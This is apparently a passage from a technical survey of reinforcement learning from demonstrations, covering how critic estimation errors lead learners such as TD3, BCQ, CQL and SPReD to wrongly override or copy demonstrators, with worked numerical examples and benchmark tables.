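Taking the minimum of the two critics made a large difference on three tasks and almost none on HalfCheetah. It corrects the training targets but doesn't make a later comparison with a demonstrator fair. TD3's actor is trained to maximize only the first critic, so a Q-filter that uses that critic still favors the actor's action, which was chosen to score well on it.

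Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation much less harmful than overestimation, because the actor avoids underrated actions and their low values don't spread. This argument is weaker when there are demonstrations, since a learner that avoids an underrated demonstrated action may be wrongly overriding the demonstrator. *Mitigating Estimation Errors by Twin TD-Regularized Actor and Critic* (2023) reports that taking the minimum of two critics' estimates does cause underestimation, usually early in learning, when demonstrations matter most. The errors cancel out if the demonstrated action and the learner's own are underrated equally. Otherwise, the minimum tends to lower the value less for the action the critics agree on more closely, which will often be the demonstrated one.

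Overestimation remains a problem in current methods. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) describes it as pervasive, and notes that it can persist throughout training.

### Actions missing from the data

The example assumed that the critic's errors were equally large for every action. In practice, the data include the demonstrated action, its reward and the state that followed, but may not include the learner's alternative. If the critic estimated the demonstrated action's value exactly and its errors on the ten alternatives stayed the same, wrongful overrides would rise from 68% to 82%, because overestimates of the demonstrated action would no longer prevent some of them. Learning more about the demonstrations is therefore not enough to make the comparison safe.

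Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, gave the name "extrapolation error" to the critic's error on such unfamiliar actions. The error can be positive or negative, but a learner that picks actions with high estimates will mostly pick overestimated ones.

Their most striking experiment used only expert data. A trained expert program controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, for a million steps, and a new learner trained on the recorded data. The learner used the same algorithm that had produced the expert but never acted itself. It quickly learned actions that the expert would not have taken, because its critic had extrapolated high values to them. The value estimates diverged and the learner failed. The demonstrations were good and the rewards were correct, so neither can explain the failure.

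The paper also gives an example with two states and two actions, A and B, in which the critic values every demonstrated action correctly but the learner still goes wrong. Taking B in the first state earns a reward of 1 and leads to the second state. Taking A in the second state earns nothing and leads back to the first. The demonstrator alternates between these two actions, which is optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9, B is worth 5.26 in the first state and A is worth 4.74 in the second.

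The learner in this example estimates an action's value in a new state from recorded uses of the same action in other states. It has one record of each action, so it assigns 5.26 to B and 4.74 to A in both states. It then takes B in both, although the demonstrator correctly took A in the second.

More varied data help, but not always enough. The algorithm that failed on Hopper learned two very simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from just 5,000 steps of random actions. Random movement covers most of what can happen in such small tasks. On Hopper, even a million steps of varied behaviour from another learner's training left the estimates highly unstable. The problem also remains when the learner has few actions to choose from, as in Atari games. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing methods on fixed records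 of these games, and they did worse than the program that had produced the records.

### Choosing only among familiar actions

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup's solution, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), restricts the learner to actions that resemble the recorded ones. In each state, a generative network trained on the data proposes ten typical actions. A second network can adjust each proposal within a small range, and the learner takes the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ's training targets also give extra weight to the lower of two critics' estimates.

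BCQ is much like behaviour cloning when it has one proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning when proposals and adjustments are unlimited. The range of adjustment therefore controls how far the learner can depart from its demonstrators. On the expert data, a wider range clearly lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable.

BCQ matched or beat the program that supplied the data in every test, though plain cloning was still the best method on expert data. Another test used 100,000 steps from a demonstrator that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. Cloning and ordinary reinforcement learning both did poorly on this data, but BCQ did much better than the demonstrator.

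If values are stored in a table, the environment is deterministic, and the records form complete episodes, the constrained learner is also guaranteed to do at least as well from any recorded state as the policy that produced the data. But BCQ can replace a demonstrated action only with another one from the data or a slight variation, so it works better when demonstrators are inconsistent than when they all share the same bad habit.

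### How an inflated value spreads

Bootstrapping carries an error on an unfamiliar action back to earlier, familiar ones. Suppose the robot arm receives −1 per step and the discount factor is 0.98. In one state, the actor selects an unrecorded action that is truly worth −10, but the critic estimates −4. An action that leads to this state then gets a target of −1 + 0.98 × (−4) = −4.92, although its true value is −10.80. The same process passes the error to still earlier actions.

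| Action | True value | Critic's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unrecorded action | −10.00 | −4.00 | 6.00 |
| One step earlier | −10.80 | −4.92 | 5.88 |
| Two steps earlier | −11.58 | −5.82 | 5.76 |
| Three steps earlier | −12.35 | −6.71 | 5.65 |

The error shrinks by only 2% per step, so fifty steps back it is still about 2.2. Suppose the demonstrator took a different action in the earliest of these states, one worth −9, and the critic estimates its value correctly. The demonstrated action is better by more than 3, but the critic rates the other action more than 2 higher. Both actions may be in the data, so checking whether they are would not reveal the error, which comes from a choice three steps later.

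Small errors also accumulate across steps. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger show that a value estimate differs from the true expected return by the discounted sum of the errors left at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.98, errors of 0.1 in the same direction at each step can put the estimate off by 5.

They also examined when such errors grow uncontrollably. With a fixed policy, the estimates settled at similar levels whether the networks that supplied the targets changed quickly or slowly. When the actor learned from the estimates, fast-changing targets made the values diverge. The actor moved towards overrated actions, whose high estimates then raised the targets for earlier actions. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* likewise identifies bootstrapping from actions outside the data as a key source of instability.

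One way to contain the spread of overestimation is to limit the value estimates. Varga's (2023) master's thesis on robots that learn from demonstrations, *Controlling the estimation bias in deep reinforcement learning problems with sparse rewards*, used tasks with a reward only for success, so the true values had to lie between 0 and 1. Standard TD3, despite its two critics, could not learn to lift a cube in simulation from human demonstrations. Learning became possible when Varga kept the estimates within their bounds and lowered the values of actions outside the demonstrations. Bounds can stop a value from exploding, but they can't correct an estimate of 0.9 for a bad action whose true value is 0.4. A critic trained on Monte Carlo returns avoids passing errors backwards, but it also lacks evidence about actions nobody has tried.

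### When trying the action corrects the error

A learner that can act may correct its own overestimates: when it tries an overrated action and gets a poor return, training on the new record lowers the estimate. In the example with ten alternatives, an average of 2.4 look better than the demonstrated action. If trying each one settled its value, the learner would return to the demonstrated action after a few failures. Overestimation can even help such a learner by leading it to explore unfamiliar actions, some of which may be better.

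Fujimoto, Meger and Precup showed how much acting matters by training two learners on Hopper at the same time, with the same algorithm and the same growing set of records. Only one learner controlled the robot. Its value estimates were stable, while the passive learner's diverged, and the passive learner did much worse in every run. The records showed the results of following the active learner's overestimates, but not the passive learner's, which were different.

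Letting the learner act does not always correct the critic's overestimates. IBRL could act freely but still failed without demonstrations in its buffer. Training a neural network on newer records can also undo an earlier correction.

A learner trained on a fixed dataset can't try the actions it overrates, so an overestimate can survive any amount of training. A learner that does act can have the same problem in parts of the task it doesn't experience. If a supervisor always stops the arm before it presses too hard on a circuit board, the critic gets no data on the consequences of pressing too hard. If a dangerous state occurs once in ten thousand episodes, the learner may not encounter it until after training has ended. In such states the demonstrations may be the only evidence, and the critic's higher estimate for an untried action is a poor reason to discard them.

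### Conservative Q-learning

BCQ restricts which actions the learner can choose. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead change the values, so that actions outside the data look less attractive. For a recorded action a_D, their method, CQL, minimises

α[log Σ exp(Q(s,a)) − Q(s,a_D)] + ½[Q(s,a_D) − y]²

The logarithm in the first term is the smooth maximum that Normalized Actor-Critic also uses. Minimizing this term therefore lowers the highest values and raises the value of the recorded action. The constant α sets the strength of this effect. The second term is the usual bootstrapping loss.

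If the recorded action has a value of 1.0 and the only other action has a value of 1.5, the bracketed expression in the first term is 0.97. With α = 1, the term pushes the recorded action's value up and the other's down, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.62. The bracketed expression is the cross-entropy loss that Fujii and colleagues used in place of DQfD's large margin. Like the margin loss, it does not depend on whether the recorded action earned a reward.

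DQfD applies its margin loss only to demonstrations, while CQL applies its own loss to every record, so it favors the actions in a learner's failed attempts as much as an expert's actions.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, CQL's critic doesn't overrate the learned policy on average. They also prove that CQL overestimates the value of recorded actions relative to the policy's own, which biases the comparison towards the demonstrator.

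The table shows results on fixed datasets, scaled so that an expert scores about 100. Soft actor-critic is a standard method that, like TD3, takes the lower of two critics' estimates.

| Task and data | Soft actor-critic | Plain cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | −1.9 | 107.0 | 104.8 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| Walker2d, expert | −0.3 | 125.7 | 153.9 |
| HalfCheetah, random and expert | 53.0 | 1.3 | 92.5 |
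| Hopper, random and expert | 5.6 | 10.1 | 110.5 |
| Walker2d, random and expert | 0.8 | 0.7 | 91.1 |

On expert data, soft actor-critic scored close to zero, while cloning, which copies the demonstrated actions, scored over 100. Using two critics therefore gives little protection when the data contain only good behaviour, probably because both can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. CQL did about as well as cloning or better on the expert data, and far better on the mixed data. Its lead was smaller on human demonstrations of kitchen tasks, where it scored 43.8 and cloning scored 33.8 with recordings of complete tasks.

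### How pessimism can protect a bad demonstration

When demonstrators take different actions in the same state, CQL supports the more common one. Suppose 90% of the records in a state show a bad action worth 0, and 10% show a good action worth 1. Each episode ends there, so bootstrapping plays no part. Setting the slope of CQL's loss to zero gives

Q(a) = y(a) − α[π(a)/μ(a) − 1]

where y(a) is the true value, μ(a) is the action's share of the records and π(a) is its probability under a policy that chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q). With α = 1, the solution is a value of 0.20 for the bad action and −0.77 for the good one. The learner has direct evidence that the good action is better, but it keeps copying the bad one. In the terms of the four-case table, CQL has replaced the risk of a wrongful override with wrongful imitation.

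The good action keeps the higher value only if α is below about 0.23. A larger α protects better against overrated, unrecorded actions but requires stronger evidence to overturn a common mistake. As with the large margin, the right setting depends on the scale of the rewards.

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL performed worse on Walker2d and HalfCheetah as the share of random actions in a mixture of random and expert data rose. This fits the example, but the mixture may also have contained fewer expert actions to learn from, which would hurt most methods. The high scores on mixed data in the table above show that pessimism doesn't always preserve bad behaviour. A robot acting at random soon falls over, so it rarely reaches the states where the expert is running. Expert actions are therefore the common ones in those states, and CQL favours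 them. Human demonstrators who share a bad habit would be a harder case, because their mistakes occur in the same states as the better actions.

### Losing a cloned policy when reinforcement learning begins

A critic's errors do the most damage when a good policy already exists. Nair and colleagues, for example, lost their cloned policy in the first epoch of reinforcement learning. The slope of an untrained critic is arbitrary, so each update moves the actor in an arbitrary direction, and no term in the loss keeps it near the cloned policy. With a sparse reward, the damage is also hard to repair, because once the arm stops succeeding, almost every new record carries the same penalty and the critic learns little about which actions used to work.

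Nair and colleagues tried to fix this by training the critic before the actor, using replay data, but that also failed. They attribute the failure to the lack of data from the current policy. A critic trained on other behaviour can still misjudge the actions this actor takes and the nearby actions it moves towards.

A pessimistic critic can also lose a good policy, but in a different way. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) trained learners on fixed data and then let them practise on a simulated task of picking up and placing an object. Three methods, including AWAC and IQL, improved slowly. The policy trained with CQL, whose critic is pessimistic, got worse as soon as practice began and needed a lot of experience to recover.

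CQL's estimates were far below the true returns. Suppose the policy's good action is worth −12, but the critic estimates −40. While exploring, the robot tries a poor action worth −25, and the critic learns its value correctly. The poor action now looks better by 15, so the actor moves towards it. The new estimate is correct, but it causes a wrongful override because the old estimate is much too low. In the experiment, performance recovered while the estimates rose to a realistic scale.

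Cal-QL adds a floor to CQL's pessimism. It replaces Q(s,a), in the part of the loss that lowers the values of the policy's actions, with

max[Q(s,a), V_ref(s)]

V_ref(s) is the value of a reference policy, normally the one that produced the data. The recorded return from that state can serve as an estimate of it. Once an action's value falls below the floor, the loss stops lowering it. If the recorded return in the example is −14, the good action's estimate should stay near or above −14, so the poor action at −25 can't rank above it.

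This change takes one line of code, and Cal-QL outperformed the best existing methods on 9 of 11 tasks. The floor is less useful when the demonstrators usually failed, because V_ref is then low and a mediocre action can still displace a much better one that the critic has underrated.

Nakamoto and colleagues kept training on the old data during practice. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) found that policies trained on fixed data failed severely when that data was dropped during practice. The paper distinguishes "unlearning", an initial drop from which the policy may recover, from "forgetting", which destroys so much of the starting policy that recovery is almost impossible. Cal-QL's performance dropped at first and then improved, but it struggled to exceed its level before practice.

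The paper's method, Warm-Start RL, runs the pretrained policy unchanged for a small number of episodes and stores them in the new buffer before training resumes. These episodes give the critic evidence about the results of the policy's own actions, which Nair and colleagues' critic lacked when they trained it on replay data.

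## Requiring confidence before departing from the demonstrator

A Q-filter compares two value estimates without accounting for how much data supports them. Other learners also estimate the critic's uncertainty and use it to decide how readily to override the demonstrator. Their rules differ most at the start of training, when the critic has had almost no training. Some copy the demonstrator at this stage, while others copy at half strength or not at all.

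### Two weights from an ensemble of critics

Zhu and colleagues replace the filter's yes-or-no decision with a weight between 0 and 1 on the cloning loss for each demonstrated action. Their method, SPReD, trains ten critics from different initial parameters. For each demonstrated state, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the ten value estimates for the demonstrated action (Q_D and σ_D) and for the actor's own action (Q_π and σ_π).

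One version, SPReD-P, treats both sets of estimates as normal distributions. Its weight is the probability that the demonstrated action is better:

p_P = Φ((Q_D − Q_π) / √(σ_D² + σ_π²))

Suppose the mean estimate is 1.0 for the demonstrated action and 1.2 for the actor's. A Q-filter would give the demonstration a weight of 0. If both estimates have a spread of 0.5, the combined spread is 0.71. The gap of 0.2 is small by comparison, so SPReD-P gives the demonstration a weight of 0.39. If both spreads are 0.05, the weight drops to 0.002, close to the Q-filter's 0.

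The other version, SPReD-E, uses the size of the demonstrated action's lead, A = Q_D − Q_π:

p_E = exp(A/β) − 1, clipped between 0 and 1

Here β is ten times the average interquartile range (the width of the middle half) of the two sets of estimates. When the actor's action has the higher mean, the weight is 0, as with the Q-filter. When the demonstrated action has a mean 0.2 higher, the weight is about 0.03 with spreads of 0.5 and 0.35 with spreads of 0.05. The Q-filter would give 1 in both cases. A demonstrated action gets full weight only if its mean is higher by about nine times the spread.

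As the spread grows without limit, SPReD-P's weight tends to one half and SPReD-E's to zero, so neither version defaults to the demonstrator. With a weight of zero, the actor follows only the gradient of a highly uncertain critic. A weight of one half may favor cloning more than it appears to, because Zhu and colleagues kept the original Q-filter method's loss coefficients, which let cloning dominate whenever the filter was open.

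To default to the demonstrator, a rule can require a lower bound on the gain to be positive. It then overrides only if

(Q_π − Q_D) − k√(σ_D² + σ_π²) > 0

where k sets how much confidence the rule demands. The table gives the weight on cloning under each rule, again with means of 1.0 for the demonstrated action and 1.2 for the actor's.

| Rule | Spreads of 0.5 | Spreads of 0.05 | Unlimited spread |
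|---|---|---|---|
| Q-filter | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1, by chance |
| SPReD-P | 0.39 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| SPReD-E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower bound, k = 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

None of these formulas accounts for correlation between a critic's errors on the two actions. Suppose three critics rate the demonstrated action at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and the actor's at 0.7, 1.2 and 1.7. Every critic rates the actor's action 0.2 higher, but the standard deviation for each action is 0.5, so SPReD-P still gives the demonstration a weight of 0.39. Zhu and colleagues tried two alternatives that don't assume normal distributions, one pairing critics at random and the other comparing every critic with every other. Both did worse than the formula at pick-and-place, but neither compared the two actions only within each critic.

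### The variance lemma

Zhu and colleagues also argue that smooth weights make training steadier. Their lemma states that the cloning gradient, averaged over a batch, varies no more with SPReD-P's weights than with a binary filter. They assume that gradients are bounded and demonstrations are independent samples.

The proof also assumes that, given the critics' estimates, the filter accepts a demonstration at random with probability p. For a gradient g, this randomness adds a variance of g²p(1 − p). Weighting the gradient by p instead removes that variance.

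The value estimates fully determine whether a real Q-filter accepts an action, so its decision isn't random. Suppose two demonstrated actions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 and the same gradient, 1. A filter that compares mean estimates accepts both, so their contributions are equal and the variance is 0. Under SPReD-P, the contributions are 0.6 and 0.9, and the variance is 0.0225. The lemma therefore fails for an ordinary filter. Its proof also doesn't cover SPReD-E.

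On a block-pushing task, gradients varied less with both versions of SPReD than with binary decisions. But smaller weights also reduce variance by shrinking the gradients, and setting every weight to zero would eliminate it, so low variance is not evidence that a rule copies the right actions.

### Eight robot tasks

The main experiments used five tasks with a simulated robot arm and three with a simulated hand that turns objects. Trained programs supplied 100 demonstrations per task, or 1,000 for stacking three blocks. The next table gives average success over five runs, after ten million steps for stacking and one million for the other tasks. The ensemble Q-filter compares the means of ten critics but still makes yes-or-no decisions. RLPD also uses ten critics and mixes demonstrations with the learner's own experience in each batch.

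| Task | Demonstrations | Q-filter | Ensemble Q-filter | RLPD | SPReD-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 20% | 79% | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| Slide a puck | 53% | 7% | 10% | 16% | 24% |
| Pick and place | 49% | 61% | 69% | 64% | 89% |
| Stack two blocks | 100% | 5% | 14% | 6% | 92% |
| Stack three blocks | 100% | 5% | 4% | 8% | 38% |
| Turn a block | 86% | 76% | 86% | 2% | 83% |
| Turn an egg | 39% | 6% | 10% | 0% | 16% |
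| Turn a pen | 37% | 21% | 26% | 0% | 29% |

The largest gain was in stacking two blocks, where the success rate was 0.920 for SPReD-E, 0.840 for SPReD-P and 0.048 for the Q-filter. The Q-filter can learn a similar task, since Nair and colleagues used it to train an arm that reached 99% with the first block already in place, so the difference is mainly in how fast the methods learn. On the hand tasks, SPReD-E and the ensemble filter performed similarly, with the filter slightly ahead at turning a block.

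Given the same value estimates, SPReD-E never copies an action more strongly than the ensemble filter does, because its weight is zero wherever the filter's is and at most 1 elsewhere. Keeping good demonstrations that the filter discarded therefore doesn't explain SPReD-E's lead on stacking, where the demonstrations were perfect. The lead must come from copying less strongly, or from differences that build up later in training. The ablations did not include a filter with a smaller cloning coefficient, which would have tested the first possibility.

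The ablations separate the effect of smooth weights from that of the number of critics. On pick-and-place, SPReD-P reached 78% with two critics and 83% with ten, while a filter with ten critics reached 69%. SPReD-E depended much more on the number of critics, scoring 15% with two and 89% with ten, because two values give a poor estimate of an interquartile range.

Zhu and colleagues also tested pick-and-place with 1 expert recording and 99 random ones. The Q-filter did worse than the same kind of learner without demonstrations, so it must have let through enough bad actions to harm learning. Both versions of SPReD still learned well. SPReD-P's weights began near one half, moved apart after about a million steps and then mostly fell towards zero. The learner therefore copied random movements at half strength for a long time, whereas a rule that defaults to the demonstrator would have begun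 by copying them at full strength.

### Learning from a mentor's results

Defaulting to the demonstrator makes more sense when there is independent reason to trust it. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, Price and Boutilier (2003) studied a learner that sees the states an expert mentor passes through but not the mentor's actions. The learner knows its own reward function, which may differ from the mentor's, and estimates values by combining the observed transitions with its own experience.

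If the learner and the mentor have the same abilities, one of the learner's actions must produce any transition it sees the mentor make, even if the learner doesn't yet know which action. The mentor's transitions therefore show what the learner could achieve. Suppose the learner's own attempts suggest that a state is worth 0.2, but the mentor moves from there to a state worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no immediate reward, the first state must be worth at least 0.9, which gives the learner a reason to explore there.

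This inference fails if the learner has too little data on the mentor or can't do what the mentor does. Price and Boutilier use a confidence test to limit the influence of misleading observations. For learners whose abilities differ from the mentor's, they add a feasibility test that checks whether the learner can reproduce a transition, and a repair step that looks for a short detour when the learner can't. The learner always decides for itself whether copying the mentor is worthwhile.

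### Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proved a guarantee for a learner that falls back on its demonstrator. The learner has a fixed dataset and knows the policy that produced it, called the baseline. "Bootstrapping" here means relying on the baseline, not training a critic on its own estimates.

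The method counts how often each action occurs in each state. If an action has fewer than N records in a state, the new policy must choose it there exactly as often as the baseline does. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N records.

Suppose the baseline grips a block from the left 50% of the time, from the right 30% and from above 20%, with estimated values of −12, −10 and −2. Only the grip from above has fewer than N records. Ordinary Q-learning would always choose it. The new policy keeps it at 20% and moves the other 80% to the grip from the right. In a version that learns Q-values directly, the training target uses the same mixture. The value carried back to earlier actions is then 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × (−10) = −8.4 instead of −2, so the doubtful estimate has much less influence.

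The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true return falls below the baseline's by no more than

ζ = [4V_max/(1 − γ)] √[(2/N) log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)] − G

V_max is the largest possible size of a return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. G is the new policy's predicted improvement over the baseline, according to a model fitted to the data. The first term allows for errors in that model and shrinks as N rises, because the new policy departs from the baseline only on actions with at least N records. If G is larger than the first term, ζ is negative and the new policy is better than the baseline with high probability.

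The bound is very loose. For a grid of 25 squares with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, returns of at most 1 and 95% confidence, N would have to be about 33 million to bring the first term down to 0.1, so in practice N is a setting to tune. Laroche and colleagues repeated their experiments on 100,000 random datasets, and their method beat the existing ones on both the average result and the average of the worst 1%. A variant that may choose a rare action less often than the baseline, but never more often, has no such guarantee but was even safer in the experiments.

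Nobody knows the exact policy of a human demonstrator. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates the baseline from the recordings and proves that a guarantee relative to the true baseline still holds. Performance dropped only slightly in its tests. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a limit on how far the policy may change, which is tighter where the data are more uncertain. This method is also provably safe, and it improved on the baseline significantly more than existing methods did.

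All of these methods need variety in the data. If a demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, every alternative has a count of zero, and the original method can only copy the demonstrator. In continuous tasks almost no state occurs twice, so the learner must replace exact counts with estimates of how familiar an action is. The guarantee for a finite number of states doesn't cover a neural network that uses such estimates.

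### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Cohen and Hutter, describes an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world based on its experience. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability passes a chosen level, then judges every plan by its lowest expected reward under any of them. At any step, it may instead defer to a mentor.

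Suppose three models have probabilities of 70%, 28% and 2%. A new action is worth 10 in the first two and −100 in the third, while a familiar action is worth 5 in all three. The new action is worth 7.8 on average, so an ordinary learner would take it. A pessimistic agent whose set of models must cover 95% of the probability ignores the third model and also takes the new action. At 99%, the set includes the third model and the agent takes the familiar action.

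Cohen and Hutter prove that, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing any event of a chosen level of complexity that has never happened before. This includes bad events that nobody thought to define. Experience can't rule out a model in which rewards collapse after an unprecedented event, so an agent with such a model in its set avoids the event. They also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while its probability of deferring falls to zero.

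The results assume that the agent's collection of models is rich enough to include both the true world and those pessimistic alternatives. They don't require a finite number of states or the Markov property. The main limitation is that Cohen and Hutter have no computationally practical algorithm except for very simple collections of models. Ten neural networks trained to predict the same rewards are a poor substitute for such a rich collection.

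### Bonuses that fade with experience

Che and colleagues use uncertainty to set the size of a bonus for demonstrated actions. Their method, Bayesian Q-learning from demonstrations (BQfD), assumes that the demonstrator chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(ηQ*), where Q* is its value under the best policy and η is a constant. Better actions are more likely, but mistakes can happen. After each ordinary update, the method corrects the values in a demonstrated state:

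Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + ηw[1(a = a_E) − exp(ηQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(ηQ(s,b))]

The indicator is 1 for the demonstrated action a_E and 0 for the others, and w is the estimated variance of the value. For two actions with equal values, with η = 3 and w = 0.1, the demonstrated action gains 0.15 and the other loses 0.15. The cross-entropy loss that Fujii and colleagues used pushes the values in the same way, but this correction weakens as the learner becomes more certain. At the start, when all the values are alike, the correction favours the demonstrator.

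Calculating the variance exactly takes a lot of computation, so Che and colleagues approximate it with a weight roughly inversely proportional to the number of times the learner has tried the action. They tested the method on a chain of 50 moves, each left or right, with a recording that always moved right. In one version, moving right led to a treasure worth 1, and both BQfD and DQfD found it much sooner than a learner without an imitation loss. In the other, it led to a bomb worth −1. BQfD learned to avoid the bomb and DQfD didn't, but the misleading recording slowed BQfD down.

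They also ran tests on six Atari games, with one human recording for each, and BQfD had the highest average score in four. In Video Pinball it scored 30,668, compared with 17,235 for DQfD and 8,619 for deep Q-learning without an imitation loss. In Ms. Pac-Man, DQfD scored 4,927 and BQfD 3,550. The averages come from only three runs, and the scores varied widely. Che and colleagues tuned BQfD's settings on Seaquest, and separately on Ms. Pac-Man, but took DQfD's settings from the original paper, which may have favoured BQfD in those two games.

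A count of attempts can mislead when rewards are sparse. A learner may try a good grasp a hundred times and fail at the next move every time. The count is then high, but the learner still knows little about what the grasp is worth once it can make that move. The bonus shrinks anyway as the count grows, much as it would on a fixed schedule.

### Sharing control with a safe controller

CHEQ applies uncertainty while the robot is acting. Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning*, combine a learner with a hand-written controller by mixing their actions:

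a = (1 − λ)a_controller + λa_learner

In CHEQ, the learner's share of the action, λ, depends on the standard deviation of five critics' value estimates for the action the learner proposes. The share is 1 when the deviation is below 0.03 and 0.2 when it is above 0.15, which leaves the controller with 80%. Between those thresholds it falls linearly, so a deviation of 0.09 gives 0.6. The learner and its critics receive λ as an input because the same proposed action has a different effect when the controller has a larger share.

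CHEQ never compares the two actions' values. If all five critics gave the learner's action similarly low values, the learner would still have full control. Mixing can also create an action that neither the controller nor the learner would choose. If the controller steers left around an obstacle and the learner steers right, the average may go straight into it.

On a simulated racing track, the controller drove safely but slowly. Fixing the learner's share at half kept failures low but also greatly reduced speed. The fastest-learning version of CHEQ left the track fewer than 20 times on average during training and performed better than the other methods that adapt the share. Cramer and colleagues also ran ten trained models on ten new tracks. The fastest-learning version completed 95% of the runs, a version with fewer updates per step completed 97%, and the controller completed all of them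 at a lower speed.

In the eight failed runs, the critics disagreed and CHEQ handed over to the controller, but the controller couldn't recover. Falling back on a demonstrator helps only if the demonstrator can handle the situation the learner has created.

### When critics agree and are wrong

These ensembles measure how much estimates depend on the starting weights and, in some methods, on which records each critic sees. They don't reveal errors that all the critics share. SPReD's ten critics have the same architecture and learn from the same batches and targets. CHEQ hides about 20% of the records from each critic, but its critics also share targets.

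Suppose ten critics' value estimates for an unrecorded action vary widely, with a spread of 3. If each critic used its own estimate in its target, with a discount factor of 0.98, the spread for the action one step earlier would be about 2.9. With a shared target, all ten learn nearly the same value for the earlier action, even though the error in the target remains.

In the earlier example of an inflated value spreading backwards, an action worth −12.35 had an estimate of −6.71, while the critic correctly valued the demonstrated action at −9. If ten critics agreed on both estimates to within 0.05, SPReD-P's weight would be almost exactly zero, and the lower-bound rule would also override the demonstrator, even though the demonstrated action is better. Adding critics would make the estimate of the spread more precise but would not reveal the error they share. In the experiments by Zhu and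 colleagues, using more than ten critics brought little gain.

SPReD's actor is also trained to raise the mean of the ten estimates, so it tends to find actions whose values the ensemble as a whole overestimates. The probability formula does not correct for this.

A calibration test could show how serious these problems are. Among demonstrated actions that SPReD-P weights near 0.9, about 90% should be better than the actor's. Researchers could check this in a simulator by trying both actions from the same state. Zhu and colleagues instead report success rates, gradient variance and changes in the weights over time. They found that estimating uncertainty with an ensemble of ten critics gave better results than using dropout. Success at pick-and-place was 83% with the ensemble and 60% with dropout, which also took about eight times as long to run. This supports ensembles as a practical choice,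 but it doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate.

Recent work still treats agreement between value estimates as certainty. Schoch and Ryll's planner has a critic with four value outputs and multiplies the critic's influence by exp(−4σ), where σ is the normalised disagreement among the outputs. In one state of a drone-flying task, the four outputs were almost identical, so the researchers concluded that the critic was certain. They did not compare disagreement with error. The fallback was also weak, because the planner succeeded in only 5% of attempts without its learned parts, compared with 79% with them.

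### The price of caution

Requiring confidence slows improvement on a poor demonstrator. Suppose each record gives a noisy measurement of an action's value with a standard deviation of 1, and the learner's action is truly better by 0.2. With n records of each action, the lower-bound rule with k = 2 typically overrides only when 0.2 exceeds 2√(2/n), which takes 200 records per action. An advantage of 0.1 takes 800. If the demonstrator is slightly worse than the learner in hundreds of states, this delay applies in each state.

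The experiments show the same drawback. When Cramer and colleagues made CHEQ hand over at lower disagreement, it left the track less often but finished training with a slightly lower return. Zhu and colleagues found that demonstrations sometimes slowed SPReD late in training on the hardest hand tasks.

A learner that always defers when uncertain may never collect the data it needs to become certain. CHEQ avoids this by keeping the learner's share of control at 20% or more, so the learner gets some experience of its own actions even where the critics disagree most. The controller therefore never has complete control, even in the states where the learner is most likely to make a mistake.

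## Demonstrations that respect constraints missing from the reward

Requiring the critics to be confident before they override a demonstrator protects the demonstration only while the critics are uncertain. But a demonstrator may respect a constraint that the reward leaves out, such as setting blocks down gently. The critics can then be confident and accurate about the reward and still override the demonstrator where the designers would not want them to.

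### A glass in the way

Suppose the robot arm must carry a block to a target, and a wine glass stands on the straight line between them. The reward is −1 per step until the block arrives, whether or not the arm knocks over the glass. The straight route takes ten steps and knocks the glass over, for a return of −9.15. The demonstrator goes around the glass in sixteen steps, for a return of −13.81.

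A Q-filter compares single actions, so it can reject part of a demonstration and keep the rest. Suppose the demonstrator's first sideways step leaves the arm still ten steps from the target. The critic's estimate assumes that the learner then takes over and heads straight through the glass, so the sideways step is valued at −1 + 0.98 × (−9.15) = −9.96. That is 0.82 below the value of the learner's own action, so the filter rejects the step. The filter keeps the grasp, the lift and the final approach, where the demonstrator's action was also the quickest, and discards exactly the actions in which the demonstrator gave up reward to protect the glass.

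A better critic discards them more reliably. The table assumes independent, normally distributed errors on the two estimates.

| Standard deviation of the critic's errors | Chance of rejecting the sideways step |
|---|---|
| 2 | 61% |
| 1 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% |

The lower-bound rule with k = 2 would keep the sideways step until the spread of each estimate fell below about 0.29. It would then override the step too, so it would delay the collision but not prevent it.

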